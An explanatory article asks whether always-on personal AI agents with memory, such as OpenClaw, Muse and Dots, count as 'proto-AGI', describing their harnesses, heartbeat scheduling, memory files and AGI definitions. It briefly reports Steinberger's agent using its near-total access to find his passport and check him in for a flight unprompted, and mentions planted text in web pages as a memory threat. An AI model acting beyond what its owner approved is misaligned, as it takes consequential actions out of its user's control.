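# Are Long-Running Personal AI Agents with Memory "Proto-AGI"?

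## What personal AI agents are and what "proto-AGI" means

A personal AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it run continuously, remember one person and act through that person's email, calendar, web browser and sometimes payment cards. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue text. The best-known personal agents are OpenClaw, which an Austrian programmer released on his own in November 2025, and products that large companies released over the following year, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots.

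Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of it or a test for it.

"Proto-AGI" is an even looser term. People use it for something that falls short of AGI but seems connected to its development, and in 2026 they have applied it both to a newly released model and to agent systems. Whether it fits personal agents depends on what the speaker means by "proto" and which part of the technology they are describing.

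### From chatbot to personal agent

A chatbot answers when someone types, then does nothing until someone types again. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes this as a session that the user sets up and watches, and that ends when the conversation stops. An agent differs first in that it takes actions. Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of a message from a coworker. A chatbot can help word a reply, whereas an agent could in theory receive the message, work out an answer and send it.

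An AI system needs more than tools to be a personal agent. In 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could operate websites using its own virtual computer (a simulated machine running in a data center). The user switched it on by choosing "agent mode" during a conversation, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* explains, and it stopped when it finished the task. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in MIT's catalogue of such systems, the AI Agent Index, reports that OpenAI had disabled memory for it at launch.

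A personal agent keeps working after its user closes the app. Meta's Muse can do this, according to *Introducing Muse* (2026), because the agent and the user's data are on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud rather than on a phone. Muse also retains what the user has told it, including details mentioned only once. In Meta's example of a dinner party, Muse suggests a menu and has the friends' dietary restrictions available before it sends the invitations.

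An agent's memory can be simple. Peter Steinberger, who wrote OpenClaw, told an audience that his agent's memory was just files on the user's laptop. A Dot's memory is separate from ordinary ChatGPT's. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that a user can ask a Dot not to use a piece of information but cannot yet delete individual memories. To clear what the Dot has retained, the user has to delete the Dot itself.

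An agent's initiative is easy to exaggerate, because a language model produces nothing until a program sends it text. Steinberger had his software send text on timers and at a regular "heartbeat", which gave the model repeated chances to suggest something. His agent also received data from a program that tracked activity on his Mac, so it would nag him to go to bed when he worked late.

Commercial agents differ in how much initiative they take. ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini Spark* (2026) gives the example of a user who has Gemini Spark, Google's agent, summarize the inbox every Monday at nine. This takes little initiative, since the user sets the schedule. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports that when a Dot has no task, it does what OpenAI calls "proactive research", using connections that let it read but not send.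 The agents in Grok Bot can pick out unfinished work and offer to take it on.

Most of these products ask for approval before taking consequential actions. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. *Google introduces personalised round-the-clock AI assistant Gemini Spark* (Aryan, 2026) reports that Adam Coimbra, who directs Google's Gemini app, called user confirmation of sensitive actions a guarantee. A Dot's owner can write rules that allow some actions without approval. So far, then, the initiative these companies advertise consists largely of proposing actions. Steinberger's own agent had more freedom. It had access to nearly everything he had, and one night it found his passport in his Dropbox, struggled through the British Airways website and checked him in for a flight.

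### From OpenClaw to Dots

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, traced OpenClaw's names through the revision history of its introductory file. The earliest he found, from 24 November 2025, was Warelay, short for WhatsApp Relay, a tool for sending and answering WhatsApp messages. The project was then called CLAWDIS, Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became OpenClaw, though many accounts start with Clawdbot. In his post announcing the name OpenClaw, Steinberger explained that "Clawd" was a pun on Claude, and that Claude's maker, Anthropic, had asked him to reconsider. When he announced the name, the project was two months old, had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and had drawn two million visitors in a single week. In mid-February 2026, as Willison noted, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would transfer OpenClaw to an independent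 foundation.

Google followed with Gemini Spark, which it announced as a "24/7 personal AI agent" at its developer conference in May 2026. Engadget's *Google's Gemini Spark is an agentic AI assistant* lists sending emails and operating the browser among the features due in the weeks after the announcement. American subscribers to Google's most expensive plan had the agent by the end of May, and Google announced a wider rollout in late July.

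SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX and formerly xAI, opened Grok Bot as an early beta on 11 August. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents the product as "AI teammates" for sales, marketing, office operations and bug fixing, so it only loosely counts as a personal agent. But the Bots work the same way as personal agents: they have a computer in the cloud, sign in to the user's tools, remember conversations and come back when something needs approval. Version 1.0 followed on 2 November. According to SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) (the maker's site had changed its name by then), a whole team can now share one Bot, which learns from everyone it works with.

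Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, through its own app and WhatsApp. It had delayed the launch in April to improve security, and said it had modeled Muse on OpenClaw, according to BOL News' *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments*. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. Its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". OpenAI first offered them on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December began extending them to subscribers who pay $20 a month and to users in Europe.

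### Model, harness and deployed agent

When someone calls one of these products intelligent, it matters whether they mean the model, the harness or the deployed agent. The model is the trained network: Muse Spark in Muse, Gemini 3.5 in Gemini Spark and, according to *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026), GPT-6 Astra in the first Dots. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools and memory and runs the loop in which the model acts. The deployed agent is the model and harness working for a particular person, with that person's accounts, permissions and accumulated notes. Two people who sign up for Muse at the same time start with the same model and harness, but a few months later they have noticeably different agents.

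In practice, an agent can be separated from the model it runs on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing in December that it had enlarged the family of models behind Dots since September, so a Dot from the autumn may now run on a different model and still be the same Dot to its owner. Deleting a Dot destroys the agent but leaves every model as it was. OpenClaw is almost entirely a harness, which Steinberger wrote as a weekend project without training a model for it.

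People can easily credit the model with what the harness does. A separate agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. If Muse doesn't make a foolish purchase, an onlooker can't tell whether Muse Spark showed good judgment or the Sentinel blocked it. Similarly, if Muse brings up in November something its user mentioned in September, that is little evidence of Muse Spark's own ability, because the software stored the detail and supplied it again at the right moment.

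"Muse is proto-AGI" could therefore be a claim about the model, Muse Spark, about the harness, or about the deployed agent. If it is about Muse Spark, it should also hold for Muse Spark in a bare chat window with no memory. If it is about the harness, it should still hold if the harness runs a different model. If it is about the deployed agent, someone has to observe what the agent does over weeks of use, because neither the model's test scores nor a diagram of the software can settle the claim.

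### Part of the way there, or an ancestor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the AGI era had begun. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, responded the next day with *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026). Bauschard's answer, given in the subtitle, was "Proto-AGI".

Judging by what has been made public, he considers Astra a big step forward at acting on its own, operating computers, learning quickly, keeping up a long line of reasoning, and working out symbolic models of worlds it hasn't met before. He says the evidence does not yet show robust human-level intelligence across the range of real life, open-ended invention, or better-than-human performance at most economically valuable work. Astra is therefore "proto-AGI" in the degree sense, because it already has part of what AGI requires and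 lacks the rest.

The result of an inventory depends on its list of requirements, which Bauschard acknowledges by setting out six rival meanings of AGI, from a human-level generalist to the start of a historical era. Someone who thinks AGI mostly means learning new things quickly will judge Astra to be much closer to it than someone who thinks AGI must be able to come up with general relativity.

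A second complication is that Bauschard was judging a model release, but part of his evidence concerned more than the model. He notes that Astra's most spectacular result came from an OpenAI-specific harness that preserved Astra's state and compacted a long interaction, replacing the full record with a shorter one so that work could continue. Some critics dismiss this as scaffolding. Bauschard is unpersuaded, since people also rely on notebooks and calculators and aren't considered less intelligent for it. That seems fair. But if the harness counts, his verdict applies to the model and harness together, and doesn't automatically apply to the same model in a different harness, such as the one around a Dot.

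In August 2026, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel used the word differently in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, and ASI is artificial superintelligence). He asked whether "our current proto-AGIs" could help build their successors. His main example is OmegaClaw, his team's agent system, which combines language models with a knowledge graph (a store of facts and the links between them) and software that reasons over it. The graph gives OmegaClaw more long-term memory than an ordinary coding agent has. Goertzel says OmegaClaw is not yet an AGI. He calls it a proto-AGI in the descent sense, because he hopes to develop AGI from it.

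In his plan, a group of OmegaClaw agents, which he calls a hive, takes a battery of tests. The hive then implements one new mechanism from the research literature, such as a new method of reasoning or controlling attention, and retakes the tests. The developers tune the mechanism, keep or drop it, and go on to the next.

Goertzel acknowledges that general intelligence may appear only when all the parts are in place. He replies that a worthwhile component should improve many measurements even before the others arrive. This is plausible, but if it is wrong, developers who test one mechanism at a time will discard parts that the finished system needs. He also concedes that the self-reinforcing cycle he hopes for is a hypothesis, because the agents' coding could stay too brittle or they could keep needing too much human help.

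The two senses call for different evidence. Someone in 1900 could have asked which flying machine had more of what an airliner has, or which one airliners would come from. The airship had more of an airliner's features, since it could already carry people through the air under its own power. But modern airliners descend from Otto Lilienthal's gliders of the 1890s, which had no engine and needed a hill to launch.

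Evidence for the degree sense comes from testing one system broadly, at one time, against a stated definition of AGI. The descent sense requires comparing a system with its modified successor. Goertzel proposes starting several variants from the same saved state, giving them the same sequence of experiences, and measuring how fast each one learns, how much it forgets, and what it can carry over to new problems. He would be impressed if the weakest abilities improved along with the strong ones, gains held up on fresh problems, and the system needed fewer minutes of human help. A single impressive demonstration would not persuade him, though it might be good evidence for the degree sense.

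In practice, people switch between the senses. Goertzel credits OmegaClaw with "some memory, some reasoning", which is a claim about degree. Bauschard considers whether Astra may be like the first smartphone, which is closer to a claim about descent.

Neither Bauschard nor Goertzel was talking about a consumer personal agent. Extending Bauschard's usage to Muse or a Dot would require showing what the running agent can do, and in particular whether months of memory and continuous operation add any ability that the model lacks by itself. Extending Goertzel's would require showing that more general systems are likely to grow out of this design. Meta modeled Muse on OpenClaw, but both are assistants, so that lineage doesn't show that the design leads to more general systems. The makers mostly use more modest terms, such as "agent" and "teammate". Meta comes closest to claiming that its product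 is an ancestor of something more general when it calls Muse "a first step" in a passage about "personal superintelligence", but the announcement gives no test for whether the later steps have followed.

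## How a personal agent plans, acts and remembers

Whether a personal agent's memory and initiative are evidence of intelligence depends on how the software produces them. OpenClaw is the easiest agent to examine because anyone can read its code and documentation. It changes quickly, and its developers have already revised several of the details below, but the basic design has stayed the same. A continuously running program calls a language model that retains nothing between calls.

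### One run of the loop

The Gateway is the OpenClaw program that runs continuously. It needs a computer that stays on, and freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* suggests a small rented server or an old desktop. When a WhatsApp message arrives, the Gateway identifies which agent and conversation it belongs to and starts a run. A timer can also start a run. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the stages of a run as intake, context assembly, a call to the model, tool use, streaming the reply, and saving.

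Memory depends most on context assembly. A model can process only the text in its context window, so before each call the harness assembles a block of text called the system prompt and places it ahead of the conversation. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, this block contains guidance on using tools, a short safety reminder and the contents of several files. It gives the user's time zone but not the current time, which the model has to get by calling a tool.

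The files come from a folder on the owner's computer, which OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes as the agent's home. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona and tone, IDENTITY.md the agent's name, and USER.md the user's preferences and relationships. (The ending ".md" stands for Markdown, plain text with simple formatting.) Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that the text of SOUL.md is already there when the model starts, so the agent doesn't choose to read it. The owner can change much of the agent's personality by rewriting that file.

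The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. To look for flights to Lisbon, for example, the model might name the web search tool and supply the dates. OpenClaw checks the inputs against the format the tool requires, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. It then calls the model again with the longer conversation, and the model produces another tool call or a reply. A long job repeats these steps many times. By default, a single run can last up to 48 hours.

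Planning happens inside the model's calls rather than in any of these stages, and the harness only encourages it. OpenClaw's system prompt instructs the model to act on a request right away, continue until it finishes or gets stuck, recover from weak tool results, and check its work before finishing. An experimental tool lets the model keep a written plan with exactly one step in progress. For larger jobs, the prompt recommends starting sub-agents, which are further runs of a model with a shorter prompt that report back when they finish. All this probably helps, but the quality of a plan depends mostly on the model, and a weak model with the same instructions will still make weak plans.

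When an agent admits "I couldn't book it", the admission may owe as much to the harness as to the model. If a tool fails, no retry succeeds, and the run is about to end without an answer, OpenClaw can call the model once more, without tools, and instruct it to report the failure rather than claim that it finished.

The harness can also add know-how through skills. A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of job, such as filing expenses. Including every skill in every prompt would waste the context window, so OpenClaw includes only a list of names, descriptions and file locations, and the model opens the full file when a task requires it. If somebody writes down how to file expenses, an agent can become much better at it in an afternoon without any change to its model. The agent may write these instructions itself, since, according to Bau Lab, it can edit and extend its own files.

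### The heartbeat

By default, OpenClaw's heartbeat starts a run every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic account, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. The scheduler sends the model a fixed message with instructions to follow any notes that come with it, not to revive tasks from earlier chats, and to answer with a set code word if nothing needs attention. If the model answers with the code word, the harness sends the user nothing. At the 30-minute interval, the heartbeat can run the model 48 times a day, so a user who gets one message may not know that the model also ran 47 times with nothing to report.

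How much initiative the agent appears to take depends heavily on the wording of that message and the settings around it. An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation described the default prompt as "intentionally broad", meant to get the agent to look through the inbox, calendar and reminders, and sometimes to ask during the day whether its human needed anything. Owners could add a checklist file with questions such as whether anything in the inbox was urgent. The current documentation calls the default prompt "intentionally narrow", and an owner who wants regular inbox reviews has to set up a scheduled job for them. OpenClaw's stated reason is that a new installation should stay quiet instead of bringing up old conversations again. The same model could therefore seem much more passive under the new default than under the old one.

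A heartbeat's cost depends on how much of the conversation is sent with it. OpenClaw estimates that sending the whole conversation can take about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per heartbeat. Starting each heartbeat in a fresh session reduces this to between 2,000 and 5,000. But the agent then doesn't see the recent conversation, so it is less likely to notice that something said yesterday has become urgent today.

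Under OpenClaw's default instructions, the agent should stay quiet between 23:00 and 08:00 unless something is urgent. It may do some work without asking, such as organizing its memory files and checking on projects.

The timer accounts for only part of the agent's initiative. It sets when the model runs, and the instructions narrow down what the model checks, but the model still has to pick out the one email in forty that matters. That takes the same kind of judgment it would need if the user pasted in the forty emails and asked which one mattered.

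### Memory files and compaction

OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* includes the default text "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity." This is literally true because, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the software has saved to disk.

Researchers often sort an agent's memory by its purpose. Working memory is what the agent is using for the task at hand, which here means the contents of the context window. Factual memory is information about the user and the world. Experiential memory is a record of earlier jobs, including what the agent tried and what worked. OpenClaw's files correspond to these only roughly:

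- USER.md holds stable facts and preferences, in the form of instructions, such as to book aisle seats. It is factual memory.
- MEMORY.md holds other lasting facts, decisions and short summaries, so it is mostly factual too.
- The daily notes, one file per date, hold details and observations. Tuesday's note might contain both a fact (a friend is vegetarian) and an experience (the airline's website rejected the first two attempts to log in).
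- Skills are experiential memory when the agent writes them after working out how to do something.

OpenClaw loads USER.md and MEMORY.md at the start of a session. When the user asks for a new session, it also loads the notes for today and yesterday. The model has to search for anything older. The search tool matches both meaning and exact words, so a search for how much the user can spend may return a note about a "budget". If MEMORY.md grows too long, the model gets a shortened copy, while the whole file stays on disk.

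Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, also uses files named SOUL.md, USER.md and MEMORY.md. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt once, at the start of a session. A new fact saved during a session goes to disk immediately but doesn't appear in the system prompt until the next session.

When a long conversation fills the context window, the harness has to compact it. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes how a model replaces the older messages with a summary and leaves the recent ones unchanged. The full conversation stays on disk, but the older messages are no longer in the model's context. Just before compacting, OpenClaw silently runs the model with a reminder to save anything important to that day's note. It skips this step if the agent isn't allowed to write to its folder, and compaction goes ahead even if the step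 is skipped or fails.

OpenClaw's *Dreaming* also describes a nightly job that tidies the agent's memory, by default at three in the morning. The software scores recent notes on six measures. Relevance counts for 30% of the score and frequency for 24%, with smaller shares for the variety of questions that led to the note, how recent it is, whether it recurred over several days, and how many concepts it contains. A note also has to pass minimum thresholds, including one for how often the agent has recalled it. A model then decides whether to add the notes that pass to MEMORY.md, merge them with existing entries or use them to replace old ones. OpenClaw rejects any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the earlier entries. The phases are named "light", "REM" and "deep" after the stages of human sleep, but they consist of a ranking formula, some calls to a model and an edit to a text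 file.

### Memory as a state that changes

A folder of notes can hold the right fact and still lead the agent to the wrong one. Orogat (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, argues that this is because most agent memory borrows its operations from ordinary databases, which create, read, update and delete individual records. Each record may be fine while the memory as a whole is not, for instance when an old deadline and its replacement sit side by side as equals. The paper therefore defines the whole memory at time t as

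M_t = (D_t, S_t, P_t)

D_t is the stored content, divided into "semantic units" that each hold the data on one subject and the history of its values. S_t is the structure that connects the units, such as a link showing that a choice of hotel depends on a budget. P_t is the set of policies for access, ingestion, revision and forgetting. Each policy has an event, a condition and an action. For example, when a budget changes, if something depends on it, the dependent item is flagged for review.

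Memory then evolves by the rule M_{t+1} = U(M_t, I_t, R_t). Here I_t is new input from outside, R_t is an operation inside the memory, and U is the function that turns the old state into the new one. Orogat defines four operations:

- Ingestion adds new information to the unit it belongs to, and retains the earlier value as history.
- Revision reconciles duplicates and contradictions, and carries a change through to whatever depends on it.
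- Forgetting reduces the influence of material that the agent seldom uses, first by compressing it, then by hiding it, and finally by archiving it where an explicit search can still find it.
- Retrieval answers a question and also raises the importance of what it found, so that facts in regular use don't fade.

The paper sets six conditions for a correct memory. Answers must give the latest value unless the question is about the past. Every change must obey the policies, and no revision may restore an outdated value as current. A change to one unit must trigger a check of the units that depend on it. The record of where information came from must survive revision and forgetting. The active part of memory must stay within a set size. Each retrieval must strengthen what it retrieves.

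Orogat argues that no system built on record-by-record operations can meet all six conditions, but calls the arguments "structural claims, not theorems". The MemState prototype shows that software can carry out the four operations. The paper doesn't test whether agents with MemState make fewer mistakes than agents with simpler memory, so the six conditions are best read as a careful list of what can go wrong.

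On that reading, OpenClaw's files clearly supply D_t. P_t is partly code and partly written instructions that the model may not follow. S_t is mostly missing, since headings and references to source notes don't record that one fact depends on another. The nightly job comes close to satisfying the last condition, because frequent recall helps a note get into MEMORY.md. Orogat would probably not accept this, since the paper requires the retrieval itself, not a later process, to change the memory. That distinction seems to matter more to database designers than to agent users.

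### A trip over three weeks

In an invented example, a user named Nadia asks her OpenClaw agent in the first week of March to plan five nights in Lisbon for no more than €3,000 in total. The agent finds flights for €900 and a hotel at €260 a night, or €1,300 for the stay, which leaves €800 for everything else. It writes the budget, the flights and the preferred hotel in its daily note. Nadia asks about the trip several times that week, and the agent looks up the budget each time. One night, the tidying job copies the €3,000 figure into MEMORY.md.

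In the second week Nadia's car breaks down. She tells the agent about the repair bill and asks it to keep the trip to €2,000. The agent puts this in that day's note.

In the third week she starts a new session and writes, "Go ahead and book the hotel." The agent should notice that the flights and the preferred hotel together cost €2,200, which is already €200 too much. It should suggest a cheaper hotel or ask her what to do.

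In Orogat's notation, the budget is a single unit with the history ⟨(€3,000, t₁, π₁), (€2,000, t₂, π₂)⟩. Each entry contains a value, the time it arrived, and its provenance π, which in both cases is a message from Nadia. A correct memory gives €2,000 as the current budget. It also links the budget to the hotel, so the budget change in the second week would have marked the hotel for review before Nadia mentioned booking it. OpenClaw's files still list the hotel as preferred, and nothing marks it as doubtful.

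The agent can go wrong in at least four ways.

**Missed retrieval.** The note with the new budget is a week old, so it doesn't load automatically. MEMORY.md does load, and it gives the old budget of €3,000. OpenClaw lets the agent answer without searching when the loaded text fully answers the question, as MEMORY.md appears to here. The nightly job can make this worse, because the old figure has been recalled over the past week and the new one may not have been recalled at all. The job can replace an outdated entry, but only once the newer note has passed the thresholds. A careful model would avoid the problem by correcting MEMORY.md as soon as Nadia changed her mind, and the default instructions encourage the agent to record lasting facts as it works.

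Even if the model does search for the Lisbon hotel budget, it may retrieve a stale fact. Nadia's first note is all about Lisbon, hotels and the budget, while her second is mainly about a car and could easily rank lower. Orogat gives a similar case, in which a project's deadline moves from 15 March to 20 April and a search by similarity may still return the March date. A capable model should be able to work out which of Nadia's notes applies if both come back with their dates, but not if only the first does.

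**A lossy summary.** If Nadia had stayed in one long conversation, compaction might have reduced the second week to "Nadia has lowered her budget". That omits the number, but the model could notice the gap and look it up. "Nadia's hotel budget is €2,000" is more dangerous because it seems complete and would permit a hotel at €400 a night. By default, OpenClaw tells the summarizing model to preserve identifiers. This should protect a booking reference but may not cover a sum of money. The exact words are still on disk and can be checked.

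An agent can save a false note. Nadia mentions that her sister spent €1,200 on a trip to Lisbon, and the agent records this as Nadia's budget. Retrieval can then work perfectly and still return the wrong budget every time. OpenClaw is designed to keep material from web pages and other untrusted sources out of long-term memory, which is a sensible defense against planted text. It doesn't prevent this error, because the misunderstanding began with the owner's message and the agent's own note, which are both trusted sources.

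In all four cases, the model could do the arithmetic correctly and still book the wrong hotel. Nadia would see only the booking. An advantage of keeping memory in plain text is that she could open the files to find out what happened. But few people will read three weeks of an assistant's notes. Memory tests can measure how often such failures occur.

Even a perfect note wouldn't stop the agent from overspending. According to OpenClaw, memory can preserve the details of an approval but doesn't enforce anything. If Nadia wants €2,000 to be a hard limit, she needs a control outside the model, such as a requirement that she approve each payment.

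### Continuity without retraining

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to text. OpenClaw doesn't learn by changing these weights, as *OpenClaw Architecture*, from the newsletter The Agent Stack, stresses. It maintains continuity by reading and writing files. An owner can confirm this by moving the agent to another computer. OpenClaw recommends backing up the workspace folder to a private online repository, and moving the agent mainly involves downloading that folder and pointing the new installation to it. If Nadia ran OpenClaw on two computers with copies of the folder, both agents would have her trip notes. If she restored a backup from the first week of March, the files would again give a budget of €3,000.

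Engineers routinely adjust a model's weights with extra examples, and a company could in principle do this for each customer. It would then have to store separate weights, or at least a separate set of adjustments, for everyone. None of the companies behind Muse, Dots, Gemini Spark and Grok Bot appears to have announced that it does this, and the material they have published about memory concerns stored information. This is weaker evidence than OpenClaw provides, because outsiders can't read those products' code. A Dot can also change models, which suggests that its memory is stored separately, since knowledge held in one model's weights would be hard to transfer to another.

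The design shows that continuity and initiative can come from text files and timers around an unchanging model, so neither is evidence by itself that the model is close to AGI. Whether accumulating notes should count as learning is a separate question, and answering it requires tests of what the agent does with its notes and a definition of AGI to compare the results with.

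## What definitions of AGI imply for these agents

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain and could do almost any work that requires human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 as a title for Ben Goertzel's next book (Burnell, Yamamori et al., *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Researchers have since defined AGI by what paid work a system can do, how it ranks against skilled adults, how efficiently it learns, and how it scores on tests like those psychologists give people.

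To apply these definitions to a single agent, suppose Nadia, who was planning the trip to Lisbon, runs OpenClaw on GPT-6 Astra. Her agent can use her email and browser, has several months of notes, and runs the model twice an hour through its heartbeat.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, an AI that only matches people, or outperforms them at only a few jobs, isn't AGI. The charter doesn't specify whether to count work by jobs, hours or wages, which people to compare the AI with, or how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may have. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but doesn't specify these things either.

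Nadia's agent does some economically valuable work, since people earn a living by booking hotels and answering other people's email. But assistants do a small share of the world's paid work, and much of the rest, such as nursing and plumbing, is physical. OpenAI may not have meant to include physical work. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the company shut down its robotics division in 2021. *Do we already have AGI?* (Todd, early 2026) took the definition to mean that an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and said this was clearly not yet true. Models have improved a lot since then, but they had a long way to go.

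The harness helps with the autonomy part of OpenAI's definition. Astra in a bare chat window is hardly autonomous, whereas Nadia's agent can keep working overnight, so the agent is somewhat closer to OpenAI's AGI than its model is. If Nadia has to confirm every payment, her agent is less autonomous, even if it would have made the same payments without her. Morris and colleagues object to making AGI depend on deployment in this way. They think a system that can do the work should count even if legal or ethical concerns stop people from using it.

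### Performance, generality and autonomy

The charter sets one threshold and has no name for a system that partly meets it. Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a series of levels instead. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do that well). A general system is "Emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. It is "Competent" at the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone.

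Morris and colleagues assign a system the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few doesn't raise its level. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at most other tasks, which made it "Emerging AGI" overall. They think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people have meant by AGI, and they match OpenAI's definition to "Exceptional AGI", two levels higher.

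The paper also says that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so by that standard it doesn't matter that Nadia's agent stores its memories in text files. The agent's ability to learn new tasks and to recognize when to ask a person for help does matter, because the paper treats both as prerequisites for generality. An agent that asked Nadia about her budget before booking an expensive hotel would be showing the second ability.

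The agent's level can't simply be measured, because Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark. Todd placed the models of early 2026 at Emerging and listed things they did worse than almost anyone: managing a project for more than a couple of days (such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom), navigating simple websites, dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, and learning from experience that no longer fits in the context window. These are largely the things a personal agent is supposed to do. But the list predates GPT-6 Astra and is probably partly out of date, so "Competent" can't be ruled out for Nadia's agent.

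"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale, from "No AI" at level 0 to "AI as an Agent" at level 5. Its example of level 5 is an autonomous personal assistant, which it lists as "not yet unlocked" and likely to require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Being personal assistants that people already use doesn't put Muse and Dots at level 5. A level 5 system is fully autonomous and is assumed to act as people would want without continuous oversight and to consult them when needed. An agent that needs approval for each purchase is well below that level.

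OpenClaw is a more awkward case because its owner can give it nearly unlimited access. Morris and colleagues say that better capabilities unlock higher levels of autonomy but don't determine which level people choose. They were mostly thinking of people who choose less autonomy than a system could handle, but an owner can also choose more, for example by giving a weak model a credit card. An agent's autonomy is therefore poor evidence of its capability.

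### "Emerging AGI" and "proto-AGI"

Morris and colleagues included a low level because they wanted to describe a path to AGI instead of a single endpoint, much as engineers use levels of driving automation for cars that can't yet drive themselves everywhere. Levels can also accommodate rival claims. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could do so many kinds of tasks. Morris and colleagues can accept much of this argument and class those models as "Emerging AGI", while adding that a system also has to do those tasks reliably.

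"Emerging AGI" covers most of what "proto-AGI" means in the degree sense, and is the better term because it has a threshold and a stated next step. But the threshold is low enough that ChatGPT and Llama 2 passed it in 2023 without a heartbeat or months of notes, so putting Nadia's agent at this level doesn't show what makes it different from a chatbot. The level doesn't cover the descent sense either, because a system qualifies by its performance, whether or not anyone will develop AGI from it.

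Other scales place their early stage of AGI at quite different levels of capability. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) calls its first level "Embryonic AGI" and includes the best AI systems of the time, which matched or outperformed people on particular benchmarks. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts "Baby AGI" two levels above agents built on language models. To reach it, a system has to keep improving itself in several domains at or above a set rate, benefit reliably from coordination, and extend itself to at least one new family of tools. The conditions also include a project of at least 30 days. Nadia's agent would easily qualify as Embryonic AGI but might well not meet the requirements for Baby AGI.

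Treating generality as all or nothing is also a problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give it five grades based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their criticism that Morris and colleagues offer only "narrow" and "general". Grades would help describe personal agents, because one that handles travel, email and shopping well but can't manage a legal dispute is neither as narrow as a chess program nor fully general.

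### Efficiency at learning new skills

OpenAI's definition and DeepMind's levels both mainly measure skill. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. We can assume that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because they had to learn the game using abilities that are also useful for other things, but a chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its amount of experience and how much the new situations differ from earlier ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* builds on this to define AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". It calls the economic definition a useful goal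 but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

Chollet's formal version separates the system that learns from the skill it produces. Two of its functions are

SkillProgramGen: ISState → [SkillProgram, SPState]

ISUpdate: [Situation, Response, Feedback, ISState] → ISState

ISState is the intelligent system's current state. The first function uses it to produce a skill program, which handles one kind of task, along with the program's working memory, SPState. The second function uses the situation, the response and the feedback to update ISState, so that the next skill program can be better. Intelligence is a property of the system that produces skill programs and updates its own state, not of the programs it produces.

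OpenClaw's skill files fit this scheme rather well. A file that explains how to submit expenses is like part of a skill program, and the agent that wrote it is the intelligent system. Chollet defines the system's state as a string of bits, which needn't be a network's weights, so a folder of notes seems to qualify. On this definition, accumulating notes can be learning. Chollet measures intelligence by how much better the agent becomes at handling situations it hasn't met, and how little experience it needs to improve.

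Suppose Nadia and a colleague have agents that run on the same model, and neither agent has seen their company's unusual expense form. Nadia's agent gets the form right from the third attempt onward, and her colleague's from the ninth. Nadia's agent turned experience into skill more efficiently. Because the model is the same, the difference probably came from the agent's harness or its notes. If her agent had started with a skill file for that form and succeeded on the first attempt, its success would have been better evidence of the file writer's ability than of the agent's.

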